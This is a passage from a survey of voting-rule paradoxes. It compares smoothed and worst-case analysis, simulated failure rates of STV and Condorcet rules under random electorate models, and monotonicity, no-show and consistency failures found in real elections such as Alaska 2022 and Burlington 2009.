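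| Requirement on STV | Worst case | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Mono¹, or participation for one voter | violated | satisfied |
| Monotonicity or participation for groups of size o(√n) | violated | satisfied |
| Mono², or participation for groups of any size | violated | violated |
| Consistency | violated | violated |

### A constant share of the voters

The results depend on how large a share of the electorate may act or be regrouped. A group of size o(√n) can move the histogram only by a distance that shrinks faster than the noise. A group with a constant share of the voters can move the histogram by a fixed distance however large the electorate is, so the histogram can start well inside one candidate's winning region and end well inside another's. Consistency allows the most regrouping, because all the voters can be divided in any way.

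Under STV, raising the winner on any constant share of the ballots, however small, can make it lose. In P, raising A on just over 6% of the ballots makes A lose. Take ten copies of P and suppose that nine of the twenty BAC voters have already switched to ABC, so that B has 51 first places and C has 50. In large multiples of this profile, raising A on slightly more than 1 ballot in 170 is enough. The adversary can start still closer to the boundary, but the ball of counterexamples is then smaller, so it takes less noise to escape it and more voters to make failure nearly certain.

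Groups of order √n fall between the two verdicts. In the STV election on the boundary from the previous section, where φ is 0.1, participation fails if a's lead over b in first places is between 1 and the size of the group. The lead has a standard deviation of about 0.42√n. The adversary's best choice is to make the average lead half the size of the group, which gives these probabilities in any large electorate:

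| Group size | Probability that participation fails |
|---|---|
| 0.1√n | 10% |
| √n | 77% |
| 2√n | 98% |

None of these probabilities tends to 0 or 1 as n grows, so at a cap of √n the rule neither smoothed-satisfies nor smoothed-violates participation.

Moulin's conflict between participation and the Condorcet criterion returns at the same scale. For every rule, Xia's lower bound on the probability of violating one of the two axioms is of order B/√n for groups of up to B voters, which reaches a constant at B = √n. When groups can contain a constant share of the voters, violations can become nearly certain for any Condorcet rule for four candidates that returns a single winner except on finitely many hyperplanes. Moulin's ten ballots can be copied many times and their shares adjusted slightly so that none of the profiles in the proof lies on a hyperplane. The proof still shows that at some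 step a bloc of identical voters gains by staying home. Each result in the proof now survives small changes to the profile, so participation fails throughout a ball around the failing profile, and the rule smoothed-violates participation for groups of any size.

The coalition size at which the probability rises also depends on the averages available to the adversary. In the 2023 paper on coalitions, Xia proves that a coalition's chance of changing a result can rise either at around √n voters or at a fixed share of the n voters. If each voter chooses between two candidates by tossing a fair coin, a coalition of about √n voters can often reverse the result. If each votes for the first candidate with probability 60%, the expected lead is 20% of the electorate, and reversing it takes 10% of the voters. A coalition of 9% then has an exponentially small chance of success, while one of 11% almost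 always succeeds. Xia's theorem does not cover coalitions right at the threshold.

### The Condorcet criterion under scoring rules

The Condorcet criterion concerns a single profile and no group of voters, but its failures under scoring rules also fill regions. Let five voters have the ranking acb and seven have bac. Candidate b is first on seven of the twelve ballots, so b is the Condorcet winner. Borda elects a, by 17 points to 14 for b and 5 for c. Small changes in the proportions of ballots affect neither result. Flanigan and colleagues give a similar pair of rankings for every scoring rule except plurality, with group sizes that depend on the rule's points. Plurality never rejects a candidate with a majority of first places, but it can reject other Condorcet winners, as on the 100-voter profile in the first section.

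Xia's theorem on scoring rules matches this. The adversary can make the probability of satisfying the criterion exponentially small exactly when some available average has a Condorcet winner whom the rule does not elect. The exception is the case described above, where the number of voters is odd and two unelected candidates tie on average.

| Rule | Condorcet criterion | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
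| Scoring rules | smoothed-violated | always satisfied |
| Maximin, Kemeny, Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze, Black | always satisfied | smoothed-violated |
| STV | smoothed-violated | smoothed-violated |

Flanigan and colleagues also studied the majority criterion, which requires electing a candidate with more than half of the first places, and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They found that, for these two axioms as well as the Condorcet criterion and consistency, scoring rules, maximin, Kemeny and Copeland smoothed-violate every axiom they violate in the worst case. They suggest this happens because simple, interpretable rules and axioms behave similarly on similar profiles, so failures occur across regions of profiles. This explains why noise does not remove the failures, but simple rules need not have them. Scoring rules, for example, are among the simplest voting rules and satisfy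 consistency.

### Violated is not the same as common

The adversary needs only one ball, however little of the space it fills, so a rule can smoothed-violate an axiom that it almost always satisfies in practice. Plurality, Borda, veto and STV all smoothed-violate the Condorcet criterion, yet on the PrefLib elections Xia found failure rates of 25.8% for veto, 7.6% for Borda, 3.2% for plurality and 0.3% for STV. Smoothed analysis therefore separates these rules no better than worst-case analysis, but it shows that the failures are not isolated cases that a little randomness would remove.

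Consistency is different because its failures can be common in the space of profiles but rare in practice. For maximin with three candidates and ballots drawn uniformly at random, margins are small compared with the number of voters, as in this electorate of 10,000, where c is the Condorcet winner.

| | a over b | c over a | b over c | Maximin winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 voters | 60 | 20 | −20 | c |
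| 110 abc, 100 bca and 90 cab voters | 100 | 80 | 120 | a |
| The other 9,700 voters | −40 | −60 | −140 | a |

Each ranking has about 1,700 voters, so there are plenty of ballots for the small group. Apart from near-ties, a split of this kind exists exactly when a losing candidate has a positive sum of margins, as a does here (60 − 20 = 40). The sum must be positive because a maximin winner among three candidates never has a negative sum, and a candidate's sums in the parts add up to its sum in the whole electorate.

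The three candidates' sums add up to zero, so either one or two of them are positive, again ignoring ties. Reversing every ballot turns one case into the other. With the maximum amount of noise, ballots are uniform, so a profile and its reverse are equally likely and two sums are positive half of the time. Maximin therefore still fails the consistency test at about half of all profiles in a large electorate.

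But those failures depend on how the voters are split. Consistency at a single profile must hold for every way of dividing the voters, including one that picks a district of 300 ballot by ballot. When the whole electorate has a clear winner, a random division almost never produces the paradox. Suppose we take 1,000 copies of the fifteen-voter example and assign each voter to one of two districts by coin toss. In each district, c leads each rival by about 500 votes, give or take about 60, and wins. To get the paradox, one district must contain at least 1,000 more abc and bca voters than other voters, although these two groups are a minority of the whole electorate. That would require someone to draw the districts that way, or voters who already live that way.

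Large-group violations of Mono² and participation also require many voters to do the same thing. In the seventeen-voter election, more than 6% of the electorate must raise A, or more than 23% must stay home. Bad weather in one region or a late endorsement could move that many voters with similar preferences without any coordination. None of them could change the result alone, except in a near-tie.

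## Failure rates under fixed random models

Researchers were estimating how often voting rules fail these axioms long before anyone proposed a smoothed model. A fixed random model has no adversary, so each combination of rule, axiom and model has a single failure rate, but the published rates disagree. For monotonicity under STV with three candidates, they range from under 1% to about a third in very close races, and sometimes higher. Much of the disagreement comes from how close the random elections are, and from whether failures are tested for one voter or for groups of any size.

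### How to draw a random electorate

Impartial Culture makes every profile equally likely, while Impartial Anonymous Culture (IAC) makes every histogram equally likely. IAC therefore gives one-sided electorates more weight than Impartial Culture does. For example, three voters ranking three candidates can form 216 profiles but only 56 histograms. A unanimous abc electorate has probability 1/216 under Impartial Culture and 1/56 under IAC. Six profiles produce the cycle abc, bca, cab, so it has probability 1/36 under Impartial Culture, but 1/56 under IAC.

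In the urn model, an urn starts with one copy of every ranking, and each voter draws one at random and returns it with k extra copies. Setting k = 0 gives Impartial Culture, and k = 1 gives IAC. With k = 10, a common choice, voters repeat earlier voters' rankings so often that most elections are lopsided.

In spatial models, voters and candidates are points on a line or in a plane, and voters rank nearer candidates higher. On a line, the rankings are single-peaked. This means that the candidates have a left-to-right order and, on each side of their favourite, voters rank candidates lower the farther they are from that favourite. Some researchers draw single-peaked rankings directly, without assigning positions to voters or candidates.

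The standard criticism of Impartial Culture is that it produces almost nothing but near-ties. With a million voters and three candidates, each candidate's share of first places is typically within a tenth of a percentage point of one third, and no candidate comes close to a majority. The quasi-impartial model in *The Australian Vote* (2025) avoids this by spreading the first-place shares widely, so majority wins keep a substantial probability however many people vote. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (McCune and Wilson, 2024) treats Impartial Culture and IAC as sources of theoretical upper bounds. Under IAC, for example, 6.25% of three-candidate elections have no Condorcet winner, while almost all real elections have one. Treating these models as upper bounds is a reasonable rule of thumb for majority cycles, but it fails for STV when the candidates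 are on a line.

### Counting histograms

Under IAC, a probability is a count of histograms divided by the total number of histograms. Schürmann (2011), in *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice*, explains the method with the Condorcet winner. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner if two inequalities hold:

- abc + acb + cab > bac + bca + cba
- abc + acb + bac > bca + cab + cba

With three candidates and three voters, a beats both b and c in 18 of the 56 histograms. By symmetry, 54 histograms have a Condorcet winner, and the other two are majority cycles. For n voters, the number of histograms in which a is the Condorcet winner is a polynomial with leading term n⁵/384 and lower terms that depend on whether n is odd or even. The total number of histograms grows like n⁵/120, so if all histograms are equally likely, the probability that a is the Condorcet winner tends to 120/384 =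 5/16, and the probability that there is none tends to 1 − 3 · 5/16 = 1/16.

Eugène Ehrhart showed that the number of integer points in a polyhedron scaled by n is given by one of finitely many polynomials in n, depending on the remainder of n modulo a fixed period. These polynomials share a leading coefficient, the polyhedron's volume, so the limiting probability under IAC is the share of histogram space that the failing region takes up. The limit is positive if that region contains a ball of robust counterexamples and 0 if failures occur only next to a boundary.

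Exact failure rates are hard to compute because the dimension is 24 with four candidates and 120 with five. Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*, needed 168 polyhedra, each with 8 to 10 constraints, to describe every participation failure of maximin with four candidates. For larger problems, researchers simulate many profiles and report the share that fail. For one problem, McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, found a rate of 24.7% by simulating 100,000 profiles and also calculated the exact limit, 191/768, or 24.9%.

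The limiting failure rate as the electorate grows can differ slightly from the rate in an electorate of realistic size. For one type of STV failure under Impartial Culture, McCune and Wilson calculated a limit of 15.8%, but a simulation of 100,000 elections with 3,901 voters each gave 15.1%. In about 2,400 of those elections, two candidates had the same number of first-place votes.

### Monotonicity under run-off rules

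Suppose, under STV with three candidates, Z is eliminated first and X beats Y in the last round. Raising X can hurt X only by taking first places from Y until Y falls below Z. At that point Y and Z have about z first places each, where z is Z's original count, and X has the remaining n − 2z. X must still lack a majority, so z must be more than n/4, and Z must beat X head to head. Miller shows that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient when any number of voters may raise X.

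Under IAC, upward monotonicity failures, where the winner would have lost with more support, occur in 13/288 of histograms, or 4.51%. *The Likelihood of Monotonicity Paradoxes in Run-off Elections* (Lepelley, Chantreuil and Berg, 1996) found rates for these failures from 1.76% to 4.51%, depending on the model. Downward failures, where a loser would have won with less support, occur in 17/864 of histograms under IAC, or 1.97%.

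Miller's conditions also make it possible to calculate how much the rate depends on closeness.

| Three-candidate elections under STV | Share with an upward failure |
|---|---|
| IAC | 4.5% |
| IAC, only rankings that fit a left-to-right order | 1.7% |
| IAC, every candidate above 25% of first places | 34% |
| IAC, all three exactly level on first places | 50% |
| Impartial Culture, many voters | about 12% |

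All upward failures under IAC occur in the roughly 13% of elections where all three candidates have more than 25% of first places. When the three are exactly tied on first places, the order of elimination is arbitrary, and the eliminated candidate would beat the eventual winner half of the time. Impartial Culture also gives near-equal first places, but the rate is lower because the head-to-head margins are nearly as small as the gaps in first places, so a candidate who trails on first places usually trails head to head as well.

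Ornstein and Norman's *Frequency of monotonicity failure under Instant Runoff Voting* (2014) used a spatial model and concluded that failures may be much more common than people had assumed. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* lists their rate as 51% for races in which the top three candidates are virtually tied. It also lists rates from Miller, including 33% for extremely close elections and as low as 10% for elections in which all three candidates have more than 25%. Plassmann and Tideman (2014) also used a spatial model and found upward failures in less than 1% of all elections. These estimates are compatible because most random elections in Plassmann and Tideman's model are not close three-way races.

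In all of these studies, any number of voters may raise the winner. If only one voter may do so, the rate tends to 0 in every row of the table except the one for exactly level candidates, as expected from the smoothed theorems for single voters. When the three candidates are level, one voter who moves X above Y is enough to eliminate Y first, so the rate stays at about 50%.

### Staying home or turning up under STV

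In *Scoring Run-off Paradoxes for Variable Electorates* (2001), Lepelley and Merlin estimated how often a three-candidate STV election has a group of voters who would have done better by abstaining. They found rates of 4.1% under IAC and 5.6% under Impartial Culture. Plassmann and Tideman's spatial model gives 0.38% to 0.47%.

McCune and Wilson studied violations of negative involvement, in which newcomers who rank a candidate last make that candidate win. Suppose a has the most first-place votes but loses the last round to b after c is eliminated. If enough voters who rank c first, b second and a last join, c overtakes b, b is eliminated instead, and a may then beat c. This failure is more common than the others because the number of newcomers is unlimited and c can start with almost no first-place votes.

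| STV, three candidates | Who acts | IAC | Impartial Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the winner | any number of voters | 4.5% | about 12% |
| Abstaining | any number with one ranking | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Joining and ranking the new winner last | any number with one ranking | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| Any of these | one voter | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |

### One voter and six Condorcet rules

Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel studied how often a single voter can gain by abstaining under Black, Baldwin, Nanson, maximin, Copeland and a rule of Tideman's that elects the candidate whose defeats have the smallest total margin (this is different from ranked pairs). The study used IAC, Impartial Culture, an urn model with ten extra copies of each drawn ranking, a spatial model with points in a square, and a Mallows model with φ = 0.8. With four candidates, the rate stayed below 4% in every model for every rule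 except Copeland.

Suppose Copeland is used with three candidates and an even number n of voters, and ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. A participation failure requires b and c to tie head to head while a beats one of them and loses to the other. For example, if b beats a and a beats c, then b wins, but if an abc voter leaves, c beats b, so all three candidates tie and a wins. Under IAC, the number of such histograms grows like n⁴/192, so the probability of a failure is about 0.6/n. Under Impartial Culture, it is about 0.27/√n.

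| Voters | IAC | Impartial Culture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 0.26% |

The failure rate under Impartial Culture falls as slowly as in the smoothed participation theorem, because every head-to-head contest is tied in expectation. Under IAC, the margins are usually a sizeable share of the electorate, so contests close enough for one vote to decide are much rarer.

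By contrast, Brandt and colleagues found that the paradox becomes much more likely as candidates are added. They simulated up to 30 candidates and 1,000 voters, mostly with a million profiles per setting. With many candidates, which rule is most vulnerable depends strongly on the model. The smoothed theorems keep the number of candidates fixed, so they do not cover this increase.

### Votes that defeat the voter's favourite

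Holliday and Pacuit simulated violations of positive involvement, in which a voter's ballot makes their own first choice lose, and found that the rate depended heavily on the test. In the first test, they drew a profile and checked whether it contained any voter whose favourite would win without them. In the second, they drew a profile and one random ranking, and checked whether adding a voter with that ranking made the voter's favourite lose. The second rate was roughly ten times lower, since only one ballot could cause a failure. Even when they added a bloc of 0.5% of the electorate, all with the same random ranking, the rate was less than half of that in the first test.

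The rates rise with the number of candidates under both tests, and under the first they fall with the number of voters once there are more than about 20. Holliday and Pacuit think that absolute rates are the wrong basis for choosing a rule. In their view, someone who prefers Split Cycle, which never violates the axiom, to Baldwin, which does, should ask how often Baldwin violates it in elections where the two rules disagree. That conditional rate is much higher than the absolute rate.

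They also compute the probability that a random newcomer makes the current winner lose, given that the winner is the newcomer's favourite, and divide it by the overall probability that the newcomer makes the winner lose. If this ratio were 1, ranking the winner first would give it no protection. Under rules that satisfy positive involvement, the ratio is 0. As the number of candidates grew, it was surprisingly large for Coombs, Baldwin, Nanson and Copeland. The high ratios persisted under IAC, the urn model and a Mallows model with two opposite centres. Defenders of these rules could still argue that a newcomer's ballot almost never matters in a large election, so the ratio is most relevant to committees and clubs.

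### Candidates on a line

*The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) allows any group to abstain, including one whose members rank the candidates differently, provided that all of them prefer the new winner. This is the broadest participation test in this section. When preferences are one-dimensional, Condorcet rules pass it at every profile, but STV often fails.

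The proof for Condorcet rules assumes that the rule elects an undefeated candidate whenever one exists, even if nobody beats everyone, as maximin does. If voters are on a line, the median voter's favourite is undefeated head to head. Suppose the rule elects an undefeated candidate a, and a group of voters who all prefer b to a stays home. Candidate a did not lose to b before, and the departures increase a's margin, so a now beats b. The remaining voters are still on the line, so some candidate is undefeated, and the rule elects such a candidate rather than b. Kamwa, Merlin and Top had already proved this for single-peaked preferences. Mohsin extends it to single-crossing preferences, where voters can be ordered so that, for any two candidates, those who prefer one are all on the same side.

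STV can fail with three candidates, L, C and R, from left to right:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35 | L C R |
| 16 | C L R |
| 15 | C R L |
| 34 | R C L |

STV eliminates C, who has 31 first places, and L then beats R by 51 to 49. If four voters who rank R first, C second and L third stay home, R has only 30 first places and is eliminated instead. C then beats L by 61 to 35, a result the four absentees prefer. A Condorcet rule elects C in both cases.

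Mohsin estimated how often some group can do this, with 100 voters and four ways of drawing the rankings:

- Evenly spaced candidates on a line and voters spread uniformly along it.
- Single-peaked rankings in which every candidate is equally likely to be a voter's favourite.
- Single-peaked rankings that are all equally likely.
- Single-crossing preferences.

| Candidates | Evenly spaced | Equal favourites | Equal rankings | Single-crossing |
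|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 68% | 11% | 6% |
| 8 | 94% | 94% | 17% | 15% |
| 9 | 96% | 95% | 66% | 18% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 45% | 20% |

With only 10 voters and 10 candidates, the first two rates are about 37%.

With three candidates, each one gets a third of the first places on average in the first two models, so STV eliminates the centrist about a third of the time. A few supporters of the losing extreme can then almost always rescue the centrist by staying home. When all four single-peaked rankings are equally likely, the centrist gets half of the first places on average and is almost never eliminated first. If instead every histogram over those four rankings is equally likely, the failure rate is 1/36, or 2.8%. Failure rates under single-peaked preferences therefore range from 0% to 32%, depending on how the voters are spread. Although the two tests are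 equivalent with three candidates, the 32% is almost six times the 5.6% rate for Impartial Culture, so Impartial Culture is not an upper bound here.

With more candidates, most participation failures involve voters at the ends of the line. Let a₁ to a₅ be the candidates from left to right, and suppose a₃ wins after a₂ is eliminated early and its votes transfer to a₃. If enough voters at the left end abstain, a₁ is eliminated before a₂, and its remaining votes transfer to a₂. Then a₂ can outlast a₃ and win, an outcome that every voter at the left end prefers to a₃ winning.

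Such a group is large in the model where each candidate is equally likely to be a voter's favourite. A voter whose favourite is a₁ can have only one single-peaked ranking, which lists the candidates in order from a₁ to the last. With ten candidates, an expected 10% of voters cast this ballot, and another 10% cast its reverse. If all single-peaked rankings are equally likely instead, each has a probability of 1/512.

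Small groups benefit most from abstaining when their favorite candidate is second from the end. In simulations with five evenly spaced candidates, three voters with the ranking a₂a₁a₃a₄a₅ got a better result by abstaining in 14.1% of profiles and a worse one in 1.2%. Three voters with the ranking a₁a₂a₃a₄a₅ got a better result in 6.8% and a worse one in 10.2%. People who know the candidates' positions and the rough distribution of voters could therefore sometimes have a reason to abstain, even without knowing the individual ballots.

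The rates near 100% call for caution because the first two models give every candidate the same expected number of first places, about ten each with ten candidates and 100 voters. Early eliminations therefore depend mostly on chance, and a few absences can change their order. Real fields of ten usually include some weak candidates. When Mohsin instead placed five candidates at random, with a continuum of voters, one of the several ways the paradox can arise was possible in about 1% of cases. The result for Condorcet rules does not depend on how the candidates are spaced.

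Felsenthal and Nurmi suggested that STV is immune when the original winner is also the Condorcet winner. A nine-voter counterexample refuted this, and Mohsin adds one with seven voters and single-peaked preferences, which relies on alphabetical tie-breaking.

### Searching for a group that gains

Testing one voter at a time is easy, because there are at most as many cases as ballots. Testing groups means checking every combination of voters, and 100 voters have about 10³⁰ subsets. Combining identical ballots reduces the number, but ten candidates still allow 3,628,800 different rankings. In 2024 Mohsin, Xia and four co-authors proved that deciding whether a profile has a group no-show paradox is NP-complete for a variety of voting rules. Checking a proposed group is easy, but no known algorithm finds one quickly on every profile, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm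 exists.

The practical way to check a profile for a no-show paradox is integer linear programming, which was also used to find the points for the consistent Condorcet rule on up to seven voters. Suppose STV elects a. For each other candidate b, a separate program is used to find the smallest group of voters ranking b above a whose absence would make b win. Its variables count the absentees with each such ranking, and yes-or-no variables record which candidate is eliminated in each round. Constraints require that candidate to have the fewest votes in that round. If none of the programs has a solution, the profile has no paradox.

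One-dimensional preferences make solving this much easier, since single-crossing profiles with ten candidates contain at most 46 different rankings. None of Mohsin's profiles took more than 90 seconds to solve. The formulation also works on profiles without this structure, for up to about 10 candidates and 100 voters.

### Few estimates for consistency

Much less work exists on consistency. McCune and Wilson (2025) know of only two earlier attempts to measure consistency failures under STV, both for three candidates, and one study of Condorcet rules. Like Xia, they count an election as a failure if any split of the electorate into two parts violates consistency.

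For three candidates, they reduce the question to a few inequalities. Suppose c goes out first and a beats b. Apart from rounding, b can win both parts of some split exactly when two conditions hold, where a and b stand for the numbers of their first places:

- b + cba > a
- b + abc + cba > acb + cab

Candidate c can win both parts exactly when a similar set of four inequalities holds. If all six rankings have equal shares, all four hold strictly. Under Impartial Culture, the probability that STV fails the test therefore tends to 100% as the number of voters grows.

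Failure is impossible when there is a majority winner, because a candidate with more than half of the first-place votes overall must also have more than half in at least one part of the electorate. McCune and Wilson used a parameter α to vary how one-sided the elections are, where 1/α corresponds to the number of extra copies in the urn model.

| α | No majority winner | Some split violates consistency |
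|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (urn with ten extra copies) | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 12% |
| 1 (IAC) | 44% | 25% |
| 2 | 66% | 42% |
| 10 | 98% | 86% |
| ∞ (Impartial Culture) | 100% | 100% |

The rate was 16.6% when voters and candidates were drawn from a normal distribution on a line. It was about the same when the voters formed two equal camps, and 11.5% when one camp was 50% larger than the other.

Under IAC and Impartial Culture, these rates are much higher than the three-candidate rates for monotonicity and participation, partly because the test allows any split of the electorate, however contrived. The two earlier studies, by Plassmann and Tideman and by Courtin and colleagues, instead drew two electorates independently and counted a failure only if both elected the same candidate and their union elected another. With three candidates and Impartial Culture, two large electorates agree on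 a winner a third of the time, so the failure rate under their test cannot exceed about 33%, while the rate for arbitrary splits is 100%.

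## Failures found in real ballots

Many election offices now publish every ranked ballot. A researcher can start from these ballots and search for ballot changes, a group of abstainers or a split of the electorate that reveals a failure. Unlike a simulation, this search needs no random model of the electorate.

Finding failures in real ballots requires some assumptions. Many voters rank only two or three candidates, and most researchers treat the ones left off a ballot as tied for last. A search that alters 6,000 ballots also assumes that whatever changed those voters' minds would not have changed anyone else's ranking, which ballot records can't confirm. Ballots don't show whether a ranking was sincere, and most files omit where the voters live. With more than three candidates, no simple test can determine whether an STV election contains a failure, so researchers use search programs that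 can miss some, which makes their counts minimums.

### One voter at a time

Xia also tested single-voter participation on the same 315 PrefLib profiles, using a fixed order to break ties. Every voter in these profiles ranked all the candidates. The table shows how often each rule satisfied participation.

| Rule | Condorcet criterion | Participation, one voter |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 96.8% | 100% |
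| Borda | 92.4% | 100% |
| Veto | 74.2% | 100% |
| STV | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Black | 100% | 99.4% |
| Copeland | 100% | 99.7% |
| Maximin, Schulze, ranked pairs | 100% | 100% |

A rate of 99.7% means one failing profile, and 99.4% means two. Xia concludes that participation is less of a concern than the Condorcet criterion, but the comparison is uneven because only a participation failure requires one ballot to be decisive. Veto scores low mainly because of profiles with more candidates than voters, where the Condorcet winner ties for first and then loses the tie-break. Such profiles would be rare in a large public election.

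Mohsin, Xia and colleagues later tested abstention by whole groups of voters on 306 PrefLib profiles and found no failures under maximin and closely related rules. The *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) lists their test.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska held a special election for its only US House seat after the sitting congressman died. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, tabulated the ballots without write-in candidates.

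| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

STV eliminated Begich, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Yet Begich was the Condorcet winner, leading Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618 in head-to-head comparisons.

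Peltola would have lost if 6,000 of the voters who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would have dropped to 52,973 first-place votes and been eliminated before Begich, who would then have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451.

Suppose instead that 6,000 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed home. Palin is again eliminated first, and Begich beats Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451, so by staying home these voters get their second choice instead of their last.

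Both failures occur only if the group of voters who switch or stay away is about 2.7% to 4.5% of the electorate. Palin led Begich by 5,163 first places, so eliminating her takes at least 5,164 voters. Begich led Peltola head to head by 8,408, so neither failure occurs with 8,408 or more. The monotonicity failure also depends on which Palin voters switch. If the 6,000 had ranked Begich second, each switch would have taken a vote from Begich as well as giving one to Peltola, and Peltola would have won.

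No single ballot could have changed this result, so STV passes both Mono¹ and the single-voter participation test here. It fails with larger groups, and would still fail if any 800 ballots changed, because each altered ballot narrows the gap between 5,163 and 8,408 by at most 4. In the terms of the smoothed results, Alaska's ballots lie inside a small ball of counterexamples.

Graham-Squire and McCune attribute the outcome to a close race with unusual politics. Two Republicans split the vote in a state that usually elects a Republican, and Palin was a polarising figure. The same three candidates met again that November, along with a fourth who received less than 2% of the vote. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) found none of the August failures in the November ballots.

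### Burlington, 2009

In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, the last three candidates were Wright with 3,297 first-place votes, Kiss with 2,982 and Montroll with 2,554. STV eliminated Montroll, the Condorcet winner, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. If 450 voters who ranked only Wright and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second had moved Kiss to the top of their ballots, Wright would have been eliminated instead, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927.

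Burlington has no matching no-show failure. At least 744 Wright voters would have had to stay home to eliminate Wright. Montroll led Kiss head-to-head by only 590 votes, so he would have lost the last round without the support of 744 voters who ranked him second. The city repealed the voting system after this election.

### Counts and denominators

Graham-Squire and McCune's American study covers 182 single-winner elections for political office, from city councils to the US Senate. It includes only elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes, because none of these failures can occur under STV when a candidate has one. Three elections had an upward monotonicity failure: the Burlington election, the Alaska election and a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis. The Minneapolis race also had a downward failure, as did a 2020 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors.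 The Alaska election had the only no-show failure.

They estimate that the same jurisdictions held at least 100 more elections that ended with a first-round majority. Including them would lower every rate by a third or more. An earlier study of California elections and Burlington shows how much the rate depends on which elections are counted. It found one upward failure, which is 0.7% of all 135 elections, 2.7% of the 37 that went to a second round and 7.7% of the 13 competitive three-candidate races.

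In *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, the same two researchers searched 1,079 elections, mostly from 2012, 2017 and 2022. Only 30 filled a single seat. The others used the multi-winner form of STV, in which a candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota of votes and any surplus passes to other candidates at reduced value.

| Contests | Number | Upward | Downward | No-show |
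|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, no first-round majority | 182 | 3 (1.6%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| US, with 100 majority wins added | 282 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Scotland, all | 1,079 | 23 (2.1%) | 17 (1.6%) | 39 (3.6%) |
| Scotland, several seats, not settled in round one | 1,026 | 22 (2.1%) | 17 (1.7%) | 38 (3.7%) |

In all, 53 Scottish elections had at least one of these failures. Nine more had a different failure, in which a losing candidate would have won a seat if fewer seats had been available. Eight of the 17 downward failures meet only a looser definition, which allows a ballot naming one candidate to be changed to name another. The published version of the American study has slightly higher rates of upward (2.2%) and downward (1.6%) failures and the same no-show rate (0.5%). The increase comes from a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, which had both kinds of monotonicity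 failure.

The Scottish no-show rate is the highest in the table partly because of the quota. In a West Lothian ward in 2022, Paul passed the quota by nine votes, and most of that surplus went to Sullivan, a candidate of the same party. Sullivan then beat Fairbairn by about two votes. If ten voters who ranked Paul first and Fairbairn second had stayed home, Paul's surplus would have been one vote, and Fairbairn would have beaten Sullivan by about four. The order of elimination doesn't change until the last seat is at stake, whereas a no-show failure with a single winner always requires an earlier change in that order.

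*Single Transferable Vote and Paradoxes of Negative and Positive Involvement* (2024) describes a failure with an even smaller trigger, in a ward in South Lanarkshire. Adding four ballots that rank Cowan first and McGinty last raises the quota from 1,270 to 1,271. Another candidate, Lennon, has exactly 1,270 votes in the second round, so he now has to wait another round for his seat. This changes the later transfers, and McGinty wins a seat he would not have won without the four ballots.

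These rates are far below those in simulations of close races, but they are also higher in closer contests. In 43 of the Scottish multi-seat contests, three candidates were within 5% of each other at some stage, and at least one of the three won a seat while at least one did not. Thirteen of these 43 contests, or 30%, had a failure of some kind. Incomplete ballots probably also lower the Scottish rates, since the typical voter there ranked only three candidates, which leaves less room to move a candidate down.

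More recent collections are larger. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, applied five variants of Borda to 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023. All five are monotone, but voters could have helped a favoured candidate by ranking fewer candidates, or by moving a compromise candidate to the top, more often than under STV. *BallotRank* (2026), which proposes a new Condorcet rule, uses 538 American elections. All but two had a Condorcet winner, compared with 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. Condorcet rules can fail participation or consistency only when some electorate in the comparison lacks a Condorcet winner, so such failures are likely to be much rarer in public elections than in online polls.

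### Splitting a real electorate

McCune and Wilson give a striking case of a consistency failure, the 2022 election for Alaska's Senate District E. Giessel had 5,653 first places, Holland 5,535 and Cacy 5,521. STV eliminated Cacy, and Giessel beat Holland by 7,883 to 5,953. But the ballots can be divided so that Holland wins both parts:

| | First places (Cacy, Giessel, Holland) | First out | Last round |
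|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 486, 624, 504 | Cacy | Holland beats Giessel, 737–735 |
| Part 2 | 5,035, 5,029, 5,031 | Giessel | Holland beats Cacy, 6,887–6,337 |

A different split lets Cacy win both parts, so each of the two losers could claim to have won twice.

Both parts of Holland's split depend on a margin of two votes, and no natural division of the district would sort voters this way. McCune and Wilson call the harm in such cases highly theoretical, but consider it more serious if the parts are meaningful groups, such as neighbourhoods. Inconsistency also causes a practical problem in every STV election. Under plurality, each polling place can report one total per candidate for officials to add up. Under STV, neither these totals nor the local winners are enough to determine the overall winner, so officials must gather the full rankings in one place before they can finish the count.

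### Does a hypothetical failure matter?

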